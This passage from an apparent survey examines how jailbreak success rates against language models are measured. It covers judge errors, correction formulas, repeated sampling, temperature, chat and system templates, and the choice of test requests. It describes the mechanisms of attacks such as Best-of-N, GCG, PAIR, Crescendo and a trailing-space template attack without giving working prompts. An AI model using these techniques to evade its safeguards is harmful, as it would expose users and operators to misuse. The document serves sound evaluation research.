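Schwinn and colleagues corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. If the judged success rate is 60% and people agree with 40% of the judge's success labels, the corrected rate is 24%. Their labels suit this calculation because precision depends only on the responses the judge flagged. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of any attack to the lowest. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, so the judge has many chances to produce a false positive.

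The human ratings also stayed roughly level as the attacks' searches progressed. The researchers take this as support for the idea that attacks mostly stop a model from refusing, without making its answers more harmful. They acknowledge that how they selected responses may have contributed here too, because those StrongREJECT's judge had flagged were unlikely to be refusals even early in the search.

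### Judges inside automated scanners

Companies that test their own models often use a vulnerability scanner, software that sends a model many attacks and reports a success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined the judges in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. About 82% of them follow fixed rules, such as searching for particular strings.

The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, producing about 23,000 responses, and saved Garak's labels. They then rescored the same responses with Grok-4.1 as a prompted judge, so only the change of judge could have caused differences in the labels. The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading.

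To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges matched GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 is also a prompted language model, so Grok-4.1 might have scored well partly by making the same mistakes. As a check, the first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This is some reassurance, but it comes from one person who was also running the study.

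Agreement with the reference varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. For requests to write malicious software, Garak's judge matched the reference on 20.7% of responses and Grok-4.1 on 95.3%. Garak's judge did better on Leak Replay, which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, with 88.0% agreement against Grok-4.1's 79.0%. String matching is better suited to finding copied text than to deciding whether code is malicious. In the Misleading category, Garak's judge agreed with the reference on only 2% of responses. Random guessing would produce far more agreement, so the two probably used different, perhaps opposite, definitions of success.

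Many of Garak's categories also test for things other than jailbreaks, such as invented software packages, so the 22 out of 25 isn't an estimate of how many jailbreak results would change under another judge.

### Why researchers still use automated judges

Researchers use automated judges mainly because human labelling costs too much. Schwinn and colleagues collected thousands of human labels but could not afford to have people check the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had classified as safe. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so 100 requests can produce a million responses. Beyer and colleagues, who criticise current safety evaluations at length, also acknowledge that many of the weaknesses have practical causes.

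Prompted judges have also done well in other settings. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which language models came close to human levels of agreement when grading open-ended text, and recent studies in which a simple prompt with grading criteria matched or outperformed more complicated methods. Those results are a good reason to use such judges, but they don't show how well the judges grade the strange responses that attacks produce.

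Human judges make mistakes too. Gao asked two people to check 80 responses whose labels had changed after the harmless additions. They disagreed on five, and in two of those cases the added refusal had misled one of them, as it had misled the language models.

Other researchers can run the same version of an automated judge on their own responses, which is an advantage over a changing group of human raters. But the judge's accuracy may still differ between the systems they compare, as it did across attacks and target models in the study by Schwinn and colleagues.

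### Correcting for a judge's errors

Gao recommends that papers report a judge's precision and detection rate on a sample of human-labelled responses, and give a precision-corrected success rate next to the raw one. On Gao's own data, the correction works well for HarmBench's classifier, changing the success rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It makes the estimate from Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse, changing it from 8.4% to 7.9%, because that judge's main fault is missing harmful responses, which precision doesn't measure.

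Precision also changes with the true success rate, so it isn't safe to correct one test's result using the precision measured on another. Suppose HarmBench's classifier kept the error rates it had in Gao's study, but only 5% of responses were harmful. It would report a success rate of about 20%. Multiplying that by the precision from Gao's data would give about 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Gao therefore advises taking the labelled sample from the same data as the success rate.

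Rearranging the earlier formula corrects for both kinds of error:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

This gives 20% for both judges: (27 − 10) / (95 − 10) for the lenient one and (11.6 − 2) / (50 − 2) for the strict one. The method fails for a judge that hardly distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. With Qwen2.5-3B, the denominator would be about 0.053, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would become an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

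Labelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses gives an estimate of the harmful rate without assuming the judge's error rates. Suppose the lenient judge flags 270 of 1,000 responses. People label 100 of the flagged responses and find 70 harmful, then label 100 of the other 730 and find 1 harmful. The estimate is 270 × 0.70 + 730 × 0.01, or about 196 harmful responses (19.6%). Each label in the unflagged sample represents about seven responses, so finding one more harmful response in that sample would raise the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points. A larger sample of unflagged responses would reduce this uncertainty.

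These corrections apply most directly to the share of responses that succeed. When a request counts as broken after a single success, the number of flagged responses also matters. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request, because one may easily be a mistake, but it is less likely that all of them are.

The evidence for the popular idea of combining several judges is weak. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 matched their reference on 88.1% of responses, compared with 89.3% for Grok-4.1 alone. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but these judges made many of the same errors.

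Replacing only the Garak scanner's worst judges improved its accuracy more than replacing all of them. When Erez and colleagues switched the first few categories to Grok-4.1, overall accuracy rose from 72% to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories switched, then fell slightly because Garak's own rules were more accurate than Grok-4.1 on some of the remaining categories.

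Researchers can also test a judge before relying on it. RAND's tool does this by editing a set of responses. Edits that preserve a response's meaning should leave the judge's score unchanged, while edits that alter the meaning should change it. In early experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, *Judge Reliability Harness* found no judge that was reliable across all the benchmarks, and changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors. Nguyen and colleagues add that the human labels used to check a judge should cover every attack, language and style of response in the test, since a judge can be accurate on one and fail on another.

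Another approach is to choose requests that are easier to judge. Schwinn and colleagues propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which their judges were most accurate, averaging 70%. Some of the improvement in accuracy may be luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The choice also changes what the success rate measures, since a model could do well on these 41 requests and still be vulnerable to attacks that elicit the kinds of harm hardest to judge.

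## How do repeated attempts and randomness change the result?

Jailbreak test results vary by chance because the target model samples its answers, many attacks search partly at random, and a judge may grade the same answer differently a second time. Extra attempts make a real success more likely, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack succeeds on a request with probability p each time it tries, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent (the outcome of one doesn't affect the odds of the next), the probability that all K of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times. Therefore:

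probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400, although the attack itself is no better.

Real attempts often break the formula's assumptions. Under greedy decoding, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt almost never changes the result. PAIR revises its prompt after each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, or it may keep refining an unpromising idea.

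The formula also applies to one request at a time. If requests differ in difficulty, applying it to a test set's average success rate overestimates the share of requests broken. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 90 attempts will break 60% of requests. The actual share is 42%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

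### Predicting the effect of a large budget

An obvious remedy is to estimate p for each request, apply the formula to each estimate, and average the results. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this usually underestimates the ASR. They ran three attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, with two target models and two judges. Their predictions of the ASR at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 12 percentage points.

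The formula is unreliable for requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. If that happens, the tester estimates its success rate as zero, and the formula predicts no success however many attempts are made, even though 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit the curve to the number of successes on each request. For large budgets, the share of unbroken requests then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. If the tester has measured the ASR at a smaller budget n, the prediction is:

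ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n / N)^α

For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the 40% still unbroken should shrink to about 16% by 1,000 attempts, for an ASR of 84%. This method reduced the average error from 12 points to 1.7. A low α means that many requests are close to immune, so the ASR climbs slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.)

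The ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed, because their ASRs rise at different speeds. Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, with an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalisation. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR against GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt per request. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher ASR, and at 1,000 attempts they reached 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

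Feng and colleagues checked their predictions against the judges' labels rather than human labels. Their method therefore predicts how many requests a judge will eventually label as broken, including those it mislabels.

### How false positives build up

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A model that never complied would therefore have a measured ASR of about 63%.

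Mistakes that cluster on a few requests inflate the result much less. Suppose the judge wrongly flags half the responses to 2% of the requests and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts it has flagged only 2% of the requests. A judge's average error rate is therefore not enough to predict the inflation over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects and combines responses.

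False positives seem to build up in practice, since correcting for them with human labels moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. That study distinguishes Best-of-N, which may collect false positives by drawing many responses, from GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's scores to guide its search. A search guided by a judge may come to favor responses that the judge wrongly marks as successful, so false positives may become more frequent as the search continues.

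### Two experiments with the attempt budget

Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses two attacks could draw from Vicuna, a small open model, and scored the results with their Qwen3 judge. In their main benchmark, DeepInception drew one response per request. The rewriting attack, which has the target model rephrase the request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, so it could draw up to 25 responses per request. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%.

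The next test allowed DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50.

DeepInception's rise from 32% to 66% is fairly easy to interpret because only the number of responses changed. If every request had a 32% chance of succeeding on each response, about 85% of requests would have succeeded at least once in five responses. The lower measured rate suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

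The fall in rewriting's success rate is harder to explain because the attack lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, and each revision depends on what came before. If five independent searches each had a 16% chance of success on every request, together they would break 58% of requests, close to the original 64%. Running fewer searches could therefore account for most of the fall, but this calculation doesn't show whether extra searches helped by adding fresh starting points or by adding responses. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once, on 50 requests, and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The new limits also didn't equalise the amount of computation, because rewriting uses the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals as well.

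Their other experiment, described in the first section, used no attack. With 100 responses to each plain request instead of one, Llama 2's ASR rose from 0% to 50% under the Qwen3 judge and to 100% under the keyword judge. They ran the model in Ollama at its default temperature of 0.8.

If every request were equally difficult, a 0.7% chance of success per response would produce the 50% figure over 100 responses. A judge with a 0.7% false positive rate that graded all 100 would also report 50% for a model that never complied. The researchers read responses informally and put the rate at about 42%, which makes it less likely that false positives explain most of the result. Their paper doesn't make clear whether the Qwen3 judge graded all 100 responses or only one that another model had selected, which would have given it fewer chances to make a mistake.

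Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out, but they note that repeated sampling may also produce more incoherent answers that fool a judge. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that a single plain request is a poor baseline for an attack that gets many attempts. An attack allowed 100 responses should be compared with 100 repeats of the plain request, or the effect of the extra attempts will look like an effect of the attack's wording.

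### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how much repeated responses vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random choices). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

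Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of requests received mixed labels across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. These figures depend on the number of responses, because a single different label makes a request count as mixed. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen's test for stability required at least 16 of the 20 labels to match. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89% failed this test, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

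More variation in sampling did not raise the rate of full compliance, which was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature may be less coherent and fail to address the request, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer.

A higher temperature can help an attacker who makes many attempts. At temperature 0, a prompt that fails once will nearly always fail again, while at a higher temperature a later response may succeed. Two tests at different temperatures could therefore produce similar attack success rates when each request gets one response but different rates when each gets 50.

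Larsen also checked how often a single response's label matched the majority label of a larger sample. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The overall ASR at temperature 1 may be more accurate than 90.3% implies, because requests wrongly counted as successes partly offset those wrongly counted as failures. These errors matter more when a researcher wants to know which requests a model is vulnerable to.

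### Counting only consistent successes

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, propose counting a request as broken only if all k checks return a harmful verdict, which is stricter than counting any single success. If each check independently has a probability p of returning a harmful verdict, all k do so with probability p^k. At p = 90%, the probability of ten harmful verdicts in a row is only about 35%.

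The experiments covered four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which explores a branching tree of revised prompts) and Crescendo (which approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns). Two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, served as judges. Increasing the number of checks from one to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same.

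The size of the drop depended on the judge's temperature. At temperature 0, ten checks gave the same ASR as one. At temperature 1, requiring ten harmful verdicts cut the ASR much more. Crescendo's ASR was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0. The paper's list of contributions describes this effect as inflating the ASR by up to 54 points, but its results show a fall of 54 points. The formula also predicts a fall, since a judge that sometimes changes its verdict will rarely return ten harmful ones in a row.

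The judge probably graded the same response in all ten checks, because the ASR didn't change at all when the judge's temperature was 0. The target model's temperature was above 0, so ten fresh responses to the same prompt would have differed, and even a perfectly consistent judge would probably have given some of them different verdicts. If the judge did grade the same response each time, the drop of 12 to 24 points reflects the judge's inconsistency and is little evidence about how reliably the jailbreak prompts work.

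Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single check overstates the ASR, but they had no human labels to show that ten checks are more accurate. The lenient judge from the previous section catches 95% of true successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. If the true ASR is 20%, one check by this judge gives a measured ASR of 27%. Requiring ten independent checks to all flag a success lowers that to 12%, because the judge has about a 40% chance of missing a true success at least once in ten checks. A majority vote of five independent checks would give about 21%. But voting doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time, and at temperature 0 its checks would be nearly identical.

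When the researchers applied the same rule during the search, so that an attack continued until a prompt had passed ten checks in a row instead of one, the ASR at ten final checks rose by 12 to 30 points. Two papers could therefore report quite different Best-of-N results because their searches stopped at different points.

The main text gives the test set as ten requests, but the margins of error in the appendix are for 1,000. Ten is more plausible because the requests came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. With five seeds, that makes 50 runs, and the 95% intervals are roughly 74% to 93% for Crescendo's higher rate and 21% to 46% for its lower one. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs share the same ten requests. Crescendo's fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but ten requests are too few to support the paper's claim that these effects don't change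 attack rankings.

### Attack noise and judge noise

Repeating an attack and regrading its responses are separate sources of variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured both as part of a study of combined defences. They compared runs using φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. If two runs break shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, and both runs break a share p₁₂, then:

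φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

φ is 1 when the two runs broke exactly the same requests, and 0 when knowing which requests one run broke doesn't help predict which ones the other broke.

The researchers ran a genetic search, which recombines and mutates framing sentences, against Vicuna with no defences on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Pairwise comparisons of three runs with different seeds gave φ values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. To measure judge noise, they graded one set of responses twice, taking a majority vote each time. The two sets of labels had an average φ of 0.93.

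The attack broke about 74% of requests on average. If two runs each break 74 of 100 requests and φ is 0.62, both break about 67 of the same requests, and each breaks about 7 that the other doesn't. Both runs have an ASR of 74%, but the outcome differs for about 14 requests. With a φ of 0.93, it would differ for only about 3. So most of the variation in this experiment came from rerunning the attack.

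Majority voting had already removed some of the judge's noise, so the comparison makes the judge look steadier than it would in many tests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge the same prompt twice at temperature 0, its label changed on 4.7% of pairs. When they reran the same prompts on the target model, 6.3% of its responses changed despite greedy decoding. The figure of 0.62 therefore includes some judge and decoding noise as well as randomness in the search.

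The figure is also specific to one attack on one model. On Llama 2, where the same attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, the three pairwise φ values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, with an average of 0.30. When successes are rare, a few requests changing outcome can shift φ considerably. The first two runs gave a value of 0.50, and its instability became clear only after the third.

Monteuuis and colleagues found a much larger effect from judge noise than Alotaibi and Ahmed, who found it small compared with attack noise. Differences in method could explain this. Monteuuis and colleagues often ran their judge at a temperature above 0 and required it to return the same verdict ten times in a row, while Alotaibi and Ahmed kept theirs at temperature 0 and used majority votes.

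A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, so repeating the grading does not reveal every error. One of the researchers labelled 80 randomly chosen responses on which all five of the judge's votes had agreed, and disagreed with the judge on 17 of them.

### Which count suits which threat?

Feng and colleagues argue that the ASR at a large budget is the best measure of risk, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one success. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that works once by luck. The two measures can give opposite impressions of a defence, as the arithmetic for ten independent attempts shows:

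| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% |

A defence might reduce an attacker's chance of success on each of ten attempts from 90% to 50%. It would seem useless if one success were enough to count as a jailbreak, and almost perfect if all ten attempts had to succeed.

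Counting a jailbreak as successful if any attempt works makes sense for an attacker who can easily retry and recognise a good answer, such as a criminal who wants one convincing phishing email. It makes less sense when the attacker can't tell good answers from bad ones. A novice who receives 100 sets of chemical instructions, only one of which would work, may have no safe way to find the working set. The success rate per response is more informative in that case.

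Counting an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds makes sense when the attacker needs the model to comply many times in a row, for example to run an automated fraud that would fail if the model refused at any step. Each attempt must use a fresh response, since grading one response ten times measures only the judge's consistency. A low score on this measure is poor evidence that a model is safe, because a model that gave harmful answers half the time would score close to zero.

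A developer may also want to know how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given ASR. In Feng and colleagues' tests, randomly changing letters and capitalization took 484 attempts per request to break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. A provider can compare such a number with its own limits on repeated requests.

Researchers don't have to choose one measure in advance. If they draw a fixed number of independent responses to each request and publish how many succeeded, readers can calculate the single-response rate and estimate both of the other measures for any budget up to the number drawn. An attack that stops at its first success doesn't provide this information, because its remaining attempts are never run.

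## How do prompts, templates and test requests change the result?

Two tests with the same judge and the same number of attempts can still give the model different input text. Up to three other pieces of text surround each request: the attack template, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the chat template that marks each turn.

On a typical chat service, a user controls only the attack template. Someone testing an open model also has to supply the system prompt and the chat template, and the testing software may fill in defaults for both.

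### The chat template

A chat model learns to refuse from training conversations formatted with its chat template. Without the template's markers, the model processes a request as ordinary text, so it may answer, refuse or continue writing the user's question.

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on two small open models with a set of 210 harmful questions. They were studying an attack that cuts a question off mid-sentence, so that the model completes the sentence instead of refusing. They found these attack success rates:

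| Model | Questions | No chat template | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Complete | 32.9% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cut off | 57.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Complete | 24.3% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Cut off | 32.6% | 65.5% |

On complete questions, Qwen3 looks safer than Llama without the chat template and much less safe with it. The template also changes how strong the attack appears. Cutting questions off raised Llama's rate by 25 points without the template but only 1.5 points with it. On Qwen3, the increase grew from 8 points without the template to 23 with it. Kim and colleagues write that the special tokens in chat templates "generally improve robustness", which fits their Llama results but not their Qwen3 results.

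The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ. Qwen3 may often have failed to give a proper answer without the template, which would lower the attack success rate without making the model any safer. The success rates are probably too high overall, because any harm score above zero counted as a success, even though the judge's instructions define scores up to 0.2 as meaning no harmful content. The same rule applied to every condition, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal.

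Smaller changes than leaving out the whole template can also affect the result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of its template that a careful researcher might use. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the version Meta recommends and on 85% with the default in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether the filter on the attack's tokens also changed between these runs. The filter probably mattered little, since the attack succeeded on 78% of requests with GCG's standard filter and Meta's template. However, the eight-point gap between templates could easily be due to chance, since the test used 100 requests.

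Adding a single space to the end of the chat template can change the result. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that this worked as an attack on six of eight open models with about 7 billion parameters, and succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B. The paper links this to the contexts in which a space appears on its own in training text.

A missing space can also weaken an attack. If the model normally puts a whitespace token before its answer but GCG's target opening omits it, the search has to overcome the model's usual formatting as well as its safety training. Beyer and colleagues found that this mistake lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat by 28 percentage points. Testers can easily miss it because software often strips the whitespace when converting tokens back into text.

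Developers haven't always made the correct template easy to find. Of the eight models in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, four had papers describing the template used in training, and five came with a template configuration on Hugging Face. One model had neither.

The markers also show the model whose turn a piece of text belongs to. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that similar attack text raised success rates by 2.8% to 5.0% when placed at the end of the user's turn, but by 34.6% to 41.4% when placed at the start of the model's answer.

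### The system prompt

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with 100 system prompts written by another model. Attack success rates ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, even though only the system prompt changed.

With 2,622 test prompts per version, chance would move each rate by only about two points either way. The choice of judge is a bigger concern. The rates probably come from a keyword judge, since Helm and colleagues describe using their other judge, GPT-4o-mini, only on a separate collection of 79 models. Some system prompts may have led Gemma to refuse in words the keyword judge didn't recognise. But the two judges' rates were strongly correlated across the 79 models (0.86), so judging errors are unlikely to explain most of the 57-point range.

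A default system prompt can affect comparisons between papers, as earlier work on Llama 2 shows. Meta's original default told the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that the same jailbreak prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B 7% of the time with a long system message and 100% of the time with none.

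This contrast probably exaggerates the protection the message gives. The researchers appear to have developed those jailbreak prompts against the model without a system message, so a high success rate in that setup is unsurprising. The 7% measures how well the prompts transferred to a setup they weren't designed for. An attacker who developed prompts against the long message might do better. The study also found that system messages made much less difference to Vicuna.

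*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested an attack that edits a model's weights to suppress refusals and found a similar difference between models. Including the default system prompt substantially lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 2 models but had little effect on Qwen models, whose default prompt contains no specific safety instructions. The attack still had a high success rate on Qwen models given Llama 2's safety prompt, so the effect depended on the model as well as the prompt's wording.

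Meta stopped recommending its safety prompt as the default for Llama 2 because users reported that it caused false refusals, according to a notice reproduced in *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024). Two papers could therefore both report using Llama 2's default settings but test it with different system prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) kept the safety prompt, so its 0% success rate for the PAIR attack on Llama 2 applies to the model with that prompt. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) still used the same prompt to match an earlier study, after finding that the choice of system prompt affected both attacks and defences.

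Removing the system prompt can make a model harder to attack. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with no system message, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 47%. A paper that reports only the model's name therefore leaves out the system prompt, which can raise or lower the success rate by tens of points.

### The attack template

Changing one detail of an attack's prompt template can greatly change its measured success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* cites results for CodeAttack, which turns a request into a code-completion task. Its success rate on Claude 2 was 24% when the task was in Python and 74% when it was in Go.

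An attack template can also include part of a chat template. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) found that some attack templates contained the marker that closes the user's turn in Llama 2's format. Removing the marker from two of them made a successful jailbreak less likely. If one tester's software strips such markers from user text and another's leaves them in, the same attack reaches the model as two different prompts.

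Beyer and colleagues recommend that automated searches exclude special tokens, so that a real user could send the resulting prompts through a chat window. They found that even widely used implementations of GCG often fail to filter out these tokens and other impossible inputs. Measured success rates may therefore include attacks that wouldn't work on a real service.

### Best, mean and union rates

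Some attacks come with several templates. PAIR, for example, comes with three sets of instructions for the attacker model that writes its prompts. The first favours role play, the second favours logical argument and the third favours appeals to authority. These instructions don't go to the target model, but they shape the prompts it receives.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested each set of instructions with one, two and three rounds of revision, making nine configurations. The researchers ran all nine on 100 HarmBench requests against two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The results for Mistral were:

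| Attacker instructions | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best rate is the highest attack success rate among the nine configurations, and the mean rate is the average of all nine rates. The union rate is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds in at least one configuration.

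| Target model | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |

A paper that reported only the 69% for Mistral could mislead readers. A developer might conclude that 31 of the 100 requests were safe from PAIR, when only 12 were safe in every configuration. Another team might repeat the test with the role-play instructions, get 53%, and think the original result had failed to reproduce. Comparisons with new attacks could also mislead, because an attack with a 65% success rate would appear to beat PAIR by 12 points if its creators ran PAIR with the role-play instructions, but to lose by 4 points if they used the appeal to authority.

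The paper summarises the gap between the best and mean rates as a share of the best rate, (best − mean) / best, which is 0.425 for Mistral and 0.312 for Qwen3. These values depend heavily on the choice of configurations. Six of the nine used fewer than three rounds, which made the attack weaker. With three rounds, the mean was 59.0% for Mistral and 66.7% for Qwen3, only about 10 and 8 points below the best. Most of the gap therefore comes from the number of rounds, and a mean over configurations is hard to interpret unless an attacker might plausibly choose those configurations.

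The union rate has a different problem because it gives the attacker more attempts. Three sets of instructions with three rounds each allow up to nine responses per request, compared with three for the best configuration alone. The researchers didn't run one set of instructions three times as a control. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that reruns of a single attack succeeded on partly different requests, so repeating the appeal to authority might also have raised PAIR's total above 69%. The union rate shows how many requests are vulnerable to these attempts, but not how much of the increase over the best single rate comes from varying the instructions.

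The same paper's other experiment tested bijection learning, which teaches a model a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher. Across 36 settings on Mistral, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the mean was 15.9%, while every request succeeded under at least one setting. But by the paper's own definition, the best setting left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so it hardly disguised the requests. Mistral may have been willing to answer many of them in plain English. Testing the plain requests would have shown how much the ciphers added.

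### Which requests are in the test set?

Kim and colleagues ran the same procedure on complete questions from two request sets. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 32.9% on the researchers' own 210 questions and 59.0% on 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, a set designed to test whether models refuse too readily. The model and judge were the same, so the requests most likely explain the 26-point gap.

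Request sets give different results partly because some contain repeated requests. AdvBench has duplicates and near-duplicates, which give some kinds of harm extra weight. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are reworded versions of a request for bomb-making instructions. An attack that worked only on those 20 would have a 20% success rate, and a developer who fixed that one weakness would cut the rate to zero. The rate would also be more uncertain than one measured on 100 distinct requests, because the 20 similar requests provide little more information than a single request.

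Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a 50-request subset that earlier researchers had chosen to remove the repeats. With so few requests, each one changes the measured success rate by two percentage points. If an attack succeeds on 25 of the 50, the 95% interval for its underlying success rate is about 36% to 64%.

Beyer and colleagues report that researchers also use subsets because they have limited computing power, want harder examples or want to filter out poor requests. They found that many papers explain their selection badly or not at all. Two papers that both name AdvBench as their test set may therefore share few requests, and a subset chosen for difficulty should give a lower rate than a random one.

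The mix of topics also affects how much an attack appears to add. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 compares plain and attacked requests across eleven kinds of hazard. The rates under attack were within eight points of each other, but the increase over plain requests ranged from −2.64 to 15.11 points. A test set with 80% of its requests from the hazard with the largest increase and 20% from the one with the smallest would give an average increase of about 11.6 points. Reversing the proportions would give about 0.9 points. Some topics are also harder to judge, so changing the topics can also change the measurement error.

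Some test requests are not clearly harmful. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and that not every developer would want a model to refuse them. If a developer permits 10 of the requests in a 100-request test, an attack could have a 10% success rate against its model without the model breaking any of the developer's rules. Beyer and colleagues argue that a jailbreak test should measure how hard it is to make a model depart from its intended behaviour, so it should contain only requests that most or all developers prohibit. They consider StrongREJECT a step in that direction because its creators compared several developers' policies before collecting requests.

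Ambiguous requests are also a problem in tests for excessive refusal. One such test includes a request for a phishing-style email to help the user recognise warning signs, and it counts a refusal as a failure. A jailbreak test could count an answer to a very similar request as a failure, because harmful requests are often disguised with a harmless-sounding purpose. A developer therefore can't improve the model's results on both tests by changing how it handles that request.

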